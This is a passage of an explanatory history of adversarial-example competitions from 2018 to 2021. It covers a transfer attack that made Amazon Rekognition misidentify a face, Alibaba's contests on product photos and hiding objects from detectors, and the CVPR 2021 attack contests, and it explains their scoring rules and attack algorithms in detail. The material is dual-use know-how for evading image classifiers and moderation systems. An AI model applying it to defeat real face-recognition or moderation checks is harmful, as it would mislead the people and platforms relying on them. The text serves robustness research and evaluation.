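Wu told Yicai Global that he had found open-source code for FaceNet, a face-recognition network developed at Google, and used it to prepare. This suggests a transfer attack. FaceNet turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person get similar lists. An attacker can alter a picture of the host until its list resembles Schwarzenegger's, then hope that Amazon's system makes the same mistake. Neither Yicai Global nor GeekPwn gives the exact procedure, and IYSWIM could presumably also adjust its pictures after seeing the results from Amazon's system.

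IYSWIM got Amazon's Rekognition service to give a wrong answer about a picture. Yicai Global writes that the team "broke into" Rekognition, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone gained access to Amazon's servers or code. Yicai Global says the team had six members, while GeekPwn says it had two.

The demonstration is limited evidence about commercial systems. It involved one face and one target, and neither account gives the perturbation budget or the number of attempts IYSWIM needed. The other teams' failures suggest that the attack was hard even for specialists. Still, the demonstration showed that a team without access to Amazon's model could make it return a chosen wrong identity under time pressure.

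GeekPwn said after the final that it would continue to promote new forms of competition. The public record of CAAD 2018 ends with that statement and does not include the rules or results of any image contests that GeekPwn held between 2019 and 2021, such as contests on person detection, faces or printed patterns.

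## Alibaba's contests on product photos, faces and object detectors, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba ran the IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge with IJCAI, a large AI conference. Two of the three organizers worked in security at Alibaba. Yuan He was an engineer in the Security Department who worked on content moderation software, and Hui Xue led more than 50 engineers and scientists who built AI tools for the department.

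In their proposal (IJCAI, 2019), the organizers describe AI systems in social networks and online shops as lucrative targets for attackers. They give no example, but a seller of banned goods would have reason to alter a product photo so that moderation software classifies it as something harmless.

The third organizer, Yiting Wang, ran Tianchi, the platform for data contests that Alibaba's cloud business had built. The organizers reported that Tianchi had hosted more than 100 contests since 2014 and attracted 250,000 participants.

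### The IJCAI-19 challenge

The challenge had the usual three tasks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. The organizers released 110,000 product photos in 110 categories and described the contest as the first to use images from online shops. Attackers could train surrogate models on these photos, and defenders could use them to train their own models.

A team from Purdue University won the targeted track. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019) give the scoring rule for attacks in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*. An attack scores 64 if it fails on a picture, and otherwise scores the average size of the change per pixel. The size of a pixel's change is the Euclidean length of the change to its three colour values, so a pixel whose red changes by 3, green by 4 and blue not at all counts as 5. The final score is the average over all pictures and all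 test models, and lower is better.

Unlike the ℓ2 distance, this measure favors changes concentrated in a few pixels. Suppose one attack changes the red value of every pixel by 10, and another changes the red value of 1% of the pixels by 100. Both have the same ℓ2 distance, but the contest score is 10 for the first and 1 for the second.

An attack that changed every colour value by about 37 would score 64, so even a clearly visible change scored better than a failed attack. In the final stage, attackers had 25 minutes for 550 pictures, or about 2.7 seconds each.

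### Adapting the ensemble to each picture

Wu and colleagues called their method EPGD, for efficient projected gradient descent. Like TsAIL's attack in 2017, it attacks the combined logits of several networks, but TsAIL had kept the weight of each network fixed. With fixed weights, the Purdue team found, the attack sometimes got stuck when one network was hard to fool. EPGD changes the weights during the attack:

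1. Start with equal weights and take a step towards the target label.
2. Check which networks now give the target label. If all of them do, stop.
3. Set the weight of every fooled network to zero and share the weight equally among the rest.
4. Choose the next step size and repeat.

If a step fools the ResNet-50 but not the VGG16, the attack computes the next gradient from the VGG16 alone. If the image then no longer fools the ResNet-50, the attack includes that network in the gradient again.

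The step size η depends on how close the attack is to success:

η = η_max − (η_max − η_min) · p/c

Here p is the weighted average probability that the networks give the target label, capped at c, which the team set to 0.5. With a minimum step of 1 and a maximum of 100, a probability of 0.1 gives a step of 80.2, and a probability of 0.4 gives 20.8. The attack therefore takes smaller steps near the boundary, where a large step would add unnecessary distance. JeromeR's DDN had checked only whether the current picture already fooled the model.

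The team ran EPGD on an Inception v3 it had trained, then continued from the result on a ResNet-50 and a VGG16 the organizers had supplied. If the attack failed to fool both, the program tried again with a larger maximum step. The first attempt left a border around the picture unchanged. When converting the result to whole numbers, the program rounded every value towards the original, so a value that had gone from 120 to 123.8 became 123.

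The scores at different stages of development show how much each part helped:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| PGD in PyTorch, two networks | 41.64 |
| PGD in TensorFlow, two networks | 41.00 |
| EPGD in TensorFlow, two networks | 39.82 |
| With the implementation tricks | 38.62 |
| With Inception v3 as a third network | 34.98 |

PyTorch and TensorFlow are software libraries for neural networks. The test models ran in TensorFlow, and small differences between the two libraries lowered the team's score by 0.64 points. EPGD gained 1.18 points over PGD, while adding a third surrogate network gained 3.64, more than everything else combined. The extra surrogate therefore helped the winning entry more than the method it is named for, much as Dong and colleagues' 2017 results would suggest.

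The winning score of 34.98 is still fairly high. About 46% of the attempts must have failed if the successful attacks changed pixels by 10 on average, or about 34% if they changed them by 20. The same code came only 23rd in the untargeted track.

The defense task is harder to assess because neither source identifies the winning defense or shows whether anyone later retested it or used it at Alibaba. The organizers wrote their proposal before the contest, and Wu and colleagues discuss only attacks.

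### The Security AI Challenger Program

Alibaba's security division and Tsinghua University also ran a longer series called the Security AI Challenger Program. According to Alibaba's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021), the contest page for the program's sixth phase, it covered text, images, video and audio. The top 20 teams in that phase got a fast track in the division's campus recruitment.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) is the organizers' report on one of the two contests in the sixth phase. Xue and He, who had organized the 2019 challenge, co-wrote it.

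The best-documented earlier phase is the fourth, a 2020 contest on object detectors. Tianchi also hosted a contest on attacking ImageNet classifiers, which may have been one of the other phases. Equationliu's *Attack-ImageNet* describes the third-place entry, which ran PGD on several adversarially trained networks at once, averaged their logits and computed the loss on flipped and resized copies of each picture. These surrogate networks came from the collection that Facebook released with its work on feature denoising, the defense that had won GeekPwn's online contest. Another phase was probably about face recognition, but its rules and results are not firmly established.

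### Hiding objects from detectors

An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and labels it. It also gives each box a confidence value and discards those below a threshold. Attackers in the 2020 contest, part of the AnalytiCup at the CIKM conference, had to make the boxes disappear.

The organizers supplied about 1,000 pictures of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, at 500 × 500 pixels. Entrants had white-box access to the detectors YOLOv4, which predicts boxes and confidence values in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. The organizers also tested every picture on two other detectors that they kept secret. *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020) reproduces the contest description, in which the organizers call the contest the first in the world to combine white-box and black-box attacks on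 several detectors.

*Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2021) describes the rules on how an attacker could change a picture. An attack could change at most 2% of the pixels, or 5,000 of 250,000. It could change each of those pixels by any amount. The changed pixels could form at most ten connected patches, and pixels that touched at a corner counted as connected.

Each picture's score against each detector was

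S = (2 − R/5000) · (1 − min(B, B′)/B)

R is the number of changed pixels, and B and B′ are the numbers of boxes on the original and altered pictures. The maximum score is just under 2 for each picture and detector, or about 8,000 over the whole contest.

Suppose a detector finds five objects. An attack that uses all 5,000 pixels and hides every object scores 1 × 1 = 1. An attack that uses 2,000 pixels and hides four scores 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. Leaving an object visible could therefore earn a higher score, though an attacker trying to get past a real detector might not accept that.

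### From faint noise to a few strong pixels

The linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues shows how an area limit changes an attack. A 500 × 500 colour picture has 750,000 values, three per pixel. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every value by 8 in the right direction shifts the output by 6,000,000m. The contest's rules let an attacker change only 5,000 pixels, or 15,000 values. Moving those by 8 shifts the output by 120,000m, a fiftieth as much.

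The attacker can compensate by making much larger changes. A mid-grey value can move by about 127 in either direction:

| | Faint noise everywhere | Strong change to 2% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 750,000 | 15,000 |
| Change to each value | 8 | 127 |
| Shift at average weights | 6,000,000m | 1,905,000m |
| ℓ∞ distance | 8 | 127 |
| ℓ2 distance | 6,928 | 15,554 |

Even the largest changes give less than a third of the original shift. To match the original shift, the attacker has to find pixels whose weights average a little over three times m. An attacker using faint noise needs only the direction in which to move each value, but one working under an area limit also has to decide which pixels to change.

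Detectors aren't linear, but their gradients can guide the choice of pixels. Most of the documented entries first built a mask M, which is 1 at the pixels the attack may change and 0 elsewhere. They then ran an attack like PGD on the patch δ:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · δ

To make objects disappear, *DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020), which came second, used a loss that adds up the amount by which each class score exceeds the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. A box that the detector already discards adds nothing to the loss, but it counts again if its score rises back above the threshold.

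Patch attacks on detectors predated the 2020 contest. *DPatch* (2018) introduced a small patch that disrupted both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The contest's scoring gave attackers a reason to use as few pixels as possible.

### The winning entry

A team from the Chongqing University of Technology placed first among 1,701 teams, with 3,761 points. In *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020) describe how they chose pixels. They had noticed that an attack affects some objects early and others only later, so choosing all the pixels from the first gradient would favor the early ones.

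Their attack alters the pixels with the largest gradients, then computes new gradients on the altered picture and selects more pixels. It repeats this up to about ten times, or until the score stops rising, and keeps the best result.

Scattered pixels would break the ten-patch rule, so the team joined them with lines. The program starts at one of the selected pixels, chosen at random, draws a line to the nearest remaining one and repeats from there. A line uses far fewer pixels than a filled shape covering the same points. Joining two points 50 pixels apart takes about 50 pixels, while a filled 50 × 50 square takes 2,500, half of the allowance.

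For pictures easy to attack with few pixels, the program selected only ten pixels and left out any connection that needed more than 100. For the hardest pictures, it selected 35 and allowed connections of up to 500. The team made this adjustment to do better on the hidden detectors, and it raised the score from about 3,560 to 3,761. Attacking both white-box detectors together raised the score more, since attacking only one had given 2,500 to 2,600.

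### Lines, crosses and grids

Other leading teams also used thin shapes. Wu, Dai and Xia centred star-shaped patches and grids on the detected boxes. Each of a detector's internal features responds to an area of the picture, and a thin shape stretched across an object reaches more of these areas than a compact block with the same number of pixels.

They tested how many grid lines to use. Against Faster R-CNN, one horizontal and one vertical line per object hid every object in 15.3% of pictures, and three lines each way raised that to 86.5%. But the extra lines changed more pixels, and the contest score was highest with two lines each way. By choosing the best shape for each picture, they hid every object from YOLOv4 in 98.3% of pictures and from Faster R-CNN in 76.5%, changing just under 1% of the pixels on average.

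Bao (2020) came fourth with crosses centred on the objects, a method described in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, and also found Faster R-CNN harder to fool than YOLOv4. Bao attributes this to Faster R-CNN considering more than ten times as many candidate boxes. Wu, Dai and Xia point instead to its finer feature map and to a step that combines all the features within a proposed region, which dilutes a local change. Neither paper tests these explanations separately.

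The clearest evidence for thin shapes comes from Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020), in *Object Hider*, who came seventh. They compared two ways of placing square patches. One used a heatmap of the detectors' gradients. The other ran a separate attack on each of several detectors and let the results vote on the best locations. They then thinned the squares into grids and tried several patch sizes for each picture:

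| | Heatmap | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Square patches | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Thinned into grids | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Grids in several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

Changing the shape and size of the patches roughly doubled the score with either method. The choice between heatmap and voting never changed the score by more than 464 points.

Zhao and colleagues nonetheless call location crucial. Zhang, Wang and Ruan, who came 17th with blockier patches, reviewed the top entries after the contest and concluded that location matters less than shape. A later experiment in *RPATTACK* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the importance of location depends on the patch limit. It compared random pixels with pixels chosen by gradient, on pictures of sheep. Without a limit on the number of patches, the two scored about the same, 1.86 and 1.84 out of a possible 4. Pixels scattered everywhere will hit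 some sensitive ones by chance. With at most ten patches, random placement fell to 1.48, while gradient-based placement scored 1.94.

### Weak results on the hidden detectors

Most of the points seem to have come from the two detectors that entrants could inspect. The white-box column below shows the scores against YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, out of about 4,000:

| Entry | Place | Total | White-box part |
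|---|---|---|---|
| Warm restarts and lines | 1st | 3,761 | |
| DPAttack | 2nd | | 2,999 |
| Bao's crosses | 4th | 3,140 | 2,784 |
| Object Hider | 7th | 3,071 | 2,760 |
| Half-neighbor masks | 17th | 2,415 | |

Bao scored 356 points on the two hidden detectors together, about 9% of the maximum. Bao calls this considerable transferability, which seems too strong. Huang and colleagues give the white-box score for Object Hider, Zhao and colleagues' entry. If their 3,071 is the score over all four detectors, as the ranking suggests, Object Hider earned only about 311 points on the hidden ones. The contest therefore mainly tested white-box attacks under an unusual budget, and its results provide little evidence about attacks on a detector whose internals are secret.

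### Later patches and the missing defenses

Huang and colleagues soon improved on the contest's results by repeatedly adding patches where the current gradient was largest and removing pixels that the attack had hardly changed. On the contest's pictures, with at most ten patches, their attack scored an average of 3.15 per picture against the two white-box detectors, compared with 3.00 for DPAttack. Without the patch limit, it scored 3.57. On VOC 2007, another standard dataset, it hid every object from both detectors by changing an average of 0.32% of the pixels.

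Researchers also moved away from fixed shapes. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) criticizes hand-designed squares and grids for ignoring the object's shape, which makes attacks less effective or uses more pixels than necessary.

These patches are a poor guide to attacks with printed objects. Entrants computed a new patch for each digital picture, and a line one pixel wide would probably not survive printing and photographing. Bao acknowledges that compact squares and circles are easier to use physically but says they waste pixels under the contest's rules. The scoring thus rewarded entrants for avoiding the kind of patch that someone could stick on a real object.

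The detector contest had no defense task, so there was no winning defense to retest. Zhao and colleagues end their paper by naming more robust detectors as future work.

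## The CVPR 2021 contest on white-box attacks against defended models

In 2021, Alibaba's security division and TSAIL, the Tsinghua group that had won the 2017 contest, organized a contest that let attackers use the models' gradients. The contests at NeurIPS and GeekPwn had hidden the defenses' internals from attackers. The new contest accompanied a CVPR workshop on adversarial machine learning and was part of Alibaba's Security AI Challenger Program.

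The organizers wanted to know how robust published defenses are. An attack can fail on a picture even when an adversarial example exists within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain under the best possible attack. The contest therefore had no defense track, and entrants competed to push the measured accuracy of existing models as low as they could.

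### Rules and results

The organizers, Dong and colleagues, said they chose only adversarially trained models because these were the strongest defenses known, always gave the same output for the same image, and had gradients that attackers could compute.

The first stage used 15 models that the entrants knew, 13 of them trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The top 100 teams went on to a second stage with 15 secret models, split the same way between the datasets, so that nobody could tune an attack to a particular defense. The first two stages used 1,000 pictures from each dataset. In the final, the organizers ran the entries of the top 20 teams on the same secret models with 10,000 pictures from each dataset.

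The attacks were untargeted, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Entrants submitted programs for ARES, the organizers' software platform for testing robustness. An attack could compute gradients through the whole model, but its loss could use only the model's logits, not the values in its inner layers.

The organizers also limited how much computation an attack could use. An attack had to average fewer than 100 gradient computations and fewer than 200 forward computations per picture. A forward computation runs the model once to get its output. Each gradient computation also counted as a forward one, so an attack that used all its gradient computations had about 100 forward computations left for checking pictures. The whole run had to finish within three hours on one V100 graphics processor.

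The score was the percentage of pictures that a model mislabeled after the attack, averaged over the 15 models. It included pictures that the model mislabeled even without the attack. Subtracting the score from 100 gives the models' mean robust accuracy.

More than 1,600 teams took part. These were the scores of the top six:

| Team | Final | Second stage | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104 | 50.93 | 52.53 |
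| UM-SIAT | 50.961 | 50.65 | 52.39 |
| S3L | 50.955 | 50.56 | 52.13 |
| BorderLine | 50.895 | 50.69 | 52.40 |
| Kanra | 50.888 | 50.65 | 52.18 |
| BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | 50.55 | 51.89 |

The final covered 150,000 model-picture pairs. First and sixth place were 0.217 points apart, which is about 326 pairs, or 22 pictures per model. Second and third place differed by about nine pairs in total.

### Better places to start

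PGD can get stuck at a local peak of the loss, where the model still gives the right label. Attackers usually restart it from another random point within the budget. But a network may produce almost the same logits for two pictures that differ only in random noise, so a restart may not help much.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed output-diversified initialization (ODI), which spreads the starting points according to the model's output. For each restart, the attack draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes a few steps that push the logits f(x) in the direction of this list of numbers, w:

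xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(xₖ))))

Here η is the step size, and Π clips the result to the budget, as in PGD. Tashiro and colleagues found that two of these steps are usually enough. The attack then continues with ordinary PGD.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and the attack draws w = (−0.6, 0.8, 0.1). The product w · f(x) is −3 + 2.4 + 0.1 = −0.5. To raise it, the attack has to lower the score for "cat" or raise the other two. If two steps change the logits to 4.2, 3.8 and 1.1, the product rises to 0.63, and PGD starts from a picture that scores nearly as high for "dog" as for "cat". The next restart draws a new w, which may push the picture toward "ship" instead.

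On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the logits of ODI's starting points were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for ordinary random starts. PGD with 20 ordinary restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 46.06%. ODI reduced it to 44.45% with the same amount of computing. After some tuning, the ODI attack reached 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per picture. The best earlier attack, which aims at different wrong labels in turn, needed 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

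The method also helps attackers who can see only labels. Tashiro and colleagues computed the directions on surrogate models and used them in place of the Boundary Attack's random steps. The resulting perturbations were about a third as large as those of two leading decision-based attacks. Brunner and Diehl had biased the Boundary Attack towards surrogate gradients in 2018.

Four of the top six teams in the CVPR contest used ODI in some form, and BorderLine used a variant of its own. Only UM-SIAT describes an attack without it. BorderLine recorded how its first-stage score rose as it added techniques:

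| Attack | First-stage score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| With ODI | 51.76 |
| Also aiming at a different wrong label in each restart | 52.09 |
| Also with momentum | 52.23 |
| With BorderLine's starting directions instead of ODI's | 52.40 |

BorderLine took its directions from real pictures. It chose another picture at random and changed the original so that the two pictures' logits pointed in similar directions. The team reasoned that a purely random direction might not resemble any output the model would give. This change added 0.17 points, while the step from PGD to ODI added 5.58.

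Better starting points probably don't account for all of those 5.58 points. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared PGD with and without ODI, using the same loss and 100 gradient steps per picture. On most CIFAR-10 models, ODI lowered accuracy by less than two points. The larger jump in BorderLine's record may also reflect other changes, such as a different loss.

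Three members of the winning team, green hand, co-wrote the paper, which develops their contest entry. They had noticed that some of ODI's random directions work better than others, and that which ones are useful depends on the model. They recorded the directions that had led to successful attacks on 11 models. On most of these models, w tended to be negative for the true label and positive for the wrong label the model ended up giving. This is expected, since such a direction lowers the true label's score and raises a wrong label's score.

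The pattern was different on a few models. Both numbers tended to be positive for feature scattering, a defense that AutoAttack had shown in 2020 to be much less robust than claimed. For a defense that uses manifold regularization, the usual signs were reversed, so the successful attacks had begun by making the model more confident in the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these models. If the gradients near the original picture are misleading, moving away from the decision boundary first may reach a point where they are more useful.

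Their attack learns this bias as it runs. It uses random directions in the first round and adds up those that led to success. Suppose three successful directions had the values −0.7, 0.2 and −0.4 for the true label. The sum is negative, so later rounds draw that value from the range −0.5 to 0.1. If the sum were positive, they would draw it from the range −0.1 to 0.5. The attack also picks one wrong label at random and sets its value to 0.8 or −0.8 by the same rule. The remaining values stay random.

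The bias helps the attack only slightly on most models. With 150 gradient steps per picture, it lowered the robust accuracy of one typical network from 55.11% to 54.96%. The drop was larger on adversarial interpolation training, another defense that had done badly under AutoAttack, where accuracy fell from 42.52% to 40.01%. When Liu and colleagues reversed the learned directions, that model's accuracy under attack was 55.47%. Starting in the wrong direction can therefore make a weak defense seem much more robust than it is.

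### Spending the steps where they count

S3L, a team from ShanghaiTech University, ran a simple PGD test on each model. On each, about 50% of the pictures were easy to attack, about 40% were almost impossible, and the remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find. The team thought that beating its rivals depended mainly on that last group.

The limit of 100 gradient steps was an average, so an attack could use fewer steps on some pictures and more on others. With 1,000 pictures, it had 100,000 steps to distribute. S3L estimated that 500 pictures would be easy, 400 impossible and 100 contested. An attack that used ten steps on each easy or impossible picture would use 9,000 steps on them and have 91,000 left for the 100 contested ones.

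| Use of the 100,000 steps | Steps for each contested picture |
|---|---|
| The same number for every picture | 100 |
| Ten steps for each easy picture, the rest shared equally | 190 |
| Ten steps for each easy and each impossible picture | 910 |

Most of the gain comes from giving up on the impossible pictures. Knowing when to stop on the easy ones is simple, because the model gives a wrong label once the attack succeeds. Telling impossible pictures from contested ones after a few steps is much harder, because the attack has so far failed on both.

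S3L's answer was a trial run with twice the permitted budget, which the team called the outside-inside attack. It works as follows:

1. Attack the picture for five steps with a budget of 2ε. On CIFAR-10, a pixel value of 100 may then go as high as 116.
2. If the model still gives the correct label, treat the picture as impossible and drop it.
3. If the model gives a wrong label, clip the perturbation back to ε, so that 116 becomes 108. Some pictures still fool the model after this and need no further work.
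4. Attack the remaining pictures with ODI and 20 steps of PGD, restarting until the steps run out.

If a picture has no adversarial example within 2ε, it can't have one within ε. But a failed five-step attack doesn't prove that there is none within 2ε, so the test can wrongly drop a picture. S3L reports that this happened in about 0.01% of cases.

The winners used the loss to decide which pictures to drop. Their later paper uses the margin loss, which is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the true one. It is negative while the model is right and rises towards zero as the attack gets closer to succeeding. At each restart, the attack ranks the pictures by this loss and drops the lowest. In the published version, it drops none in the first round and raises the share dropped by ten percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The remaining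 pictures get more steps each time, from 25 in the first round up to 50.

To check that the loss is a usable guide, Liu and colleagues ran an ODI attack on five models for 2,000 steps and recorded which pictures the models eventually misclassified. These pictures tended to have higher losses than the rest, and the difference grew as the attack went on. This is why their own attack drops few pictures at first and more later.

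Other teams found different ways to save steps. Kanra ran many short attacks of six steps each, two for ODI and four for raising the loss, then sent only the most promising results to a longer attack with momentum. BalaBala2020 added up perturbations computed for different pictures and tried the combined pattern on pictures that had resisted so far. Building the pattern needed no new gradients, and an attack could check the results with its spare forward computations.

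### A loss that doesn't saturate

UM-SIAT consisted of Yunrui Yu of the University of Macau and Xitong Gao of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. They worked on a problem Croce and Hein had described in 2020, in which very large class scores leave the usual cross-entropy loss with almost no gradient.

Yu and Gao's solution is to divide all the logits by the lead that the true label has over its closest rival before computing the loss L:

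L(z / (z_y − max z_i), y)

Here z is the list of logits, z_y is the logit of the true label, and the maximum is over all wrong labels i.

Suppose the logits are 50, 20 and 10, and the first label is correct. The correct label's probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹³, which is too little for the 32-bit numbers networks normally use, so it rounds to exactly 1. The first logit leads the second by 30, and dividing all three by that lead gives 1.67, 0.67 and 0.33, which lowers the correct label's probability to about 0.61. With the divisor held fixed, the loss has a clear gradient again. A network with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has a lead of 3 and gives the same three values after division, so a defense gains nothing by scaling up its logits.

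The team's program also chose its strategy for each model. It began with ten steps of the untargeted attack, then targeted the three most likely wrong labels. If accuracy dropped sharply during this phase, the program classified the model as weak and split the remaining steps among nine target labels. Otherwise it continued with the untargeted attack. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. UM-SIAT's program automated only one small decision of that kind, but it still took second place on models that the team had never seen.

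This loss came from *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021), but Yu and Gao could not use that attack's main idea because the contest allowed only losses based on the logits. *LAFEAT* attacks a network's latent features, which are the values in its inner layers. The attacker first trains small additional classifiers to predict the label from these features, then perturbs the picture to fool both them and the final output. On several defenses that had reported high accuracy under PGD, attacking an early layer alone was enough to make the final output wrong.

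The two leading teams disagree about how efficient it is to attack latent features. Yu and colleagues call LAFEAT much more efficient than earlier attacks because it needs fewer steps to succeed. Liu and colleagues call the time and memory it needs unacceptable because someone has to train the extra classifiers for every defense, often without access to the training data. LAFEAT seems reasonable for studying one defense closely, but it would be awkward to use on fifty defenses.

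### Adaptive Auto Attack against AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues published their method as Adaptive Auto Attack. They compared it with AutoAttack on 47 defenses, 35 trained on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, keeping the same settings throughout. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered every model's robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 points on average.

It also used, on average, 10.4 times fewer forward computations than AutoAttack, but only 5.4 times fewer gradient computations, which take longer. Much of the saving comes from leaving out Square Attack, AutoAttack's query-based part. Square Attack uses all of its 5,000 queries on every picture that survives, so it must have accounted for more than 2,600 of the about 4,200 forward computations per picture that AutoAttack made for the TRADES network.

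The reduction in computation was smaller on ImageNet, where Adaptive Auto Attack used 5.6 times fewer forward computations and 2.9 times fewer gradients on one ResNet-50. It was also smaller for feature scattering, with 2.7 times fewer forward computations and 1.5 times fewer gradients.

With its published settings, the attack computed about 178 gradients per image on the TRADES network, well above the contest's limit of 100, so the contest entry must have been a version that computed fewer.

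Several of the defenses in the comparison were also among the contest's 30 models, and the table below shows five of them. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, and the two PGD columns use 100 gradient steps per picture, about as many as the contest allowed:

| Defense | Claimed | PGD | PGD with ODI | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04 | 60.55 | 60.23 | 60.04 | 59.98 |
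| MART | 65.04 | 58.09 | 56.80 | 56.29 | 56.20 |
| Self-adaptive training | 58.03 | 54.39 | 53.62 | 53.33 | 53.20 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| Feature scattering | 60.60 | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 |

For the first four defenses, PGD with ODI comes within about half a point of AutoAttack. AutoAttack had already corrected the inflated claims, such as the one for MART, and the contest's winning method lowered measured robustness by only another tenth of a point. For these models, the contest mainly contributed a faster test. For feature scattering, however, 100 steps with ODI still overstate robustness by more than six points.

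### What the narrow spread shows

The 15 secret models had a mean robust accuracy of 48.9% against the winning attack and 49.1% against the sixth-placed one. The leading teams had worked on different parts of the attack, including starting points, the choice of pictures and the loss, but got almost the same results. Together with the later comparison, this suggests that attacks of this type had little room to improve against adversarially trained networks. The networks' measured robust accuracy is probably close to the true one for these budgets, and adversarial training gives real protection on about half of the pictures.

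The evidence is not conclusive, because all six teams used gradient-based attacks under the same step limit and could have missed the same adversarial examples. Formal verification could settle some cases by proving that a picture has no adversarial example within the perturbation limit. S3L considered verification but found that the contest's access restrictions ruled it out.

The scores were also close because of the choice of models. The organizers picked defenses with usable gradients and no randomness, and PGD and its variants work well against such defenses. More defenses like feature scattering would probably have spread the scores further apart. The 15 secret models were also less varied than their number suggests. Five came from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, the study of training settings that had retrained TRADES, and two more came from other papers by members of the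 organizing group.

The contest provides no evidence about several other types of defense:

- **Randomized defenses.** These change their answers from one query to the next, so an attacker has to average over many runs, which the step limit would have made expensive. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), the Tsinghua group had found that randomized defenses resist query-based attacks better than other defenses do.
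- **Detectors.** A defense that recognizes an altered picture and refuses to label it would not fit the scoring, which counted only right and wrong labels.
- **Other distances and budgets.** All the tests used ℓ∞ distance and a single budget for each dataset. The group's 2020 paper had recommended plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, because one figure can hide differences between defenses.

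The contest results also provide little information about individual defenses, because the organizers published only averages over all the models. In the later comparison, the winners' attack lowered the accuracy of TRADES, one of the known models, only 0.07 points further than AutoAttack did.

### The ARES benchmark

After the contest, the organizers set up a public leaderboard, ARES-Bench. It tested defenses with standard attacks such as 100-step PGD and with the contest's five best entries. It accepted new attacks as well as new defenses, whereas RobustBench ranks only defenses.

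The contest ran on a platform that the group had presented at CVPR in 2020 under the name RealSafe, with 15 attacks and 16 defenses, according to the slides for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. In an appendix to that year's paper, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) explain that they built their own platform because existing ones, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, lacked some of the attacks they wanted to run.

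The benchmark's original software ran on TensorFlow. thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, the current version from the Tsinghua group, runs on PyTorch and also covers attacks on object detectors and methods for training robust models. In March 2026 its project page still offered the software but did not mention the contest or its leaderboard. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last change to the code as October 2023.

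## The CVPR 2021 contest on unrestricted attacks

The other contest at the CVPR 2021 workshop allowed unrestricted attacks, which can change an image by any amount as long as people still recognize the original object. Su's (2021) *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* announced it as the first online contest "with no limit on the scale of perturbation". In their report, Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers don't need to keep their changes invisible, and point to attacks that recolour a photograph, alter its texture or add motion blur. But most of the leading entries added noise under an ℓ∞ limit, much as attackers had done since 2017.

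### Three stages

The organizers took 15 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing ones that the target models labeled correctly. They split these 15,000 pictures into three sets of 5,000, one for each stage. The attacks were untargeted.

In the first two stages, entrants altered the pictures on their own computers and uploaded the results. They had no access to the target models, so they had to rely on transfer. Alibaba's rules allowed five uploads a day, so teams could use their scores to adjust their settings.

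The first-stage targets were an EfficientNet-B5, a ResNeXt-101 and an Inception v4. For the second stage, which lasted a week, the organizers used three larger networks: an EfficientNet-L2, a ResNeSt-269 and the vision transformer ViT-Large. As a simple defense, they padded and blurred every picture before the networks labeled it. None of these networks is described as adversarially trained.

Ten of the twenty finalists qualified by their second-stage scores, and experts chose the other ten from lower-ranked teams without seeing the teams' names. The finalists submitted their programs, which the organizers ran on 5,000 private images. Chen and colleagues do not name the models targeted in the final.

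### The machine score

In the first two stages, a program calculated the score:

score = 100 × success rate × S_FID × S_LPIPS

The success rate is the share of pictures that the target models mislabeled. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and penalize damage to the pictures.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures, in this case the originals and the altered versions. A network, usually Inception v3, turns each picture into a list of features. FID compares the mean m of these features in each set and their covariance C, which records how widely they vary and which ones vary together:

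FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the originals have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the altered pictures have 13 and 6, the FID is 3² + 2² = 13. The organizers converted the distance into a factor:

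S_FID = √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200)

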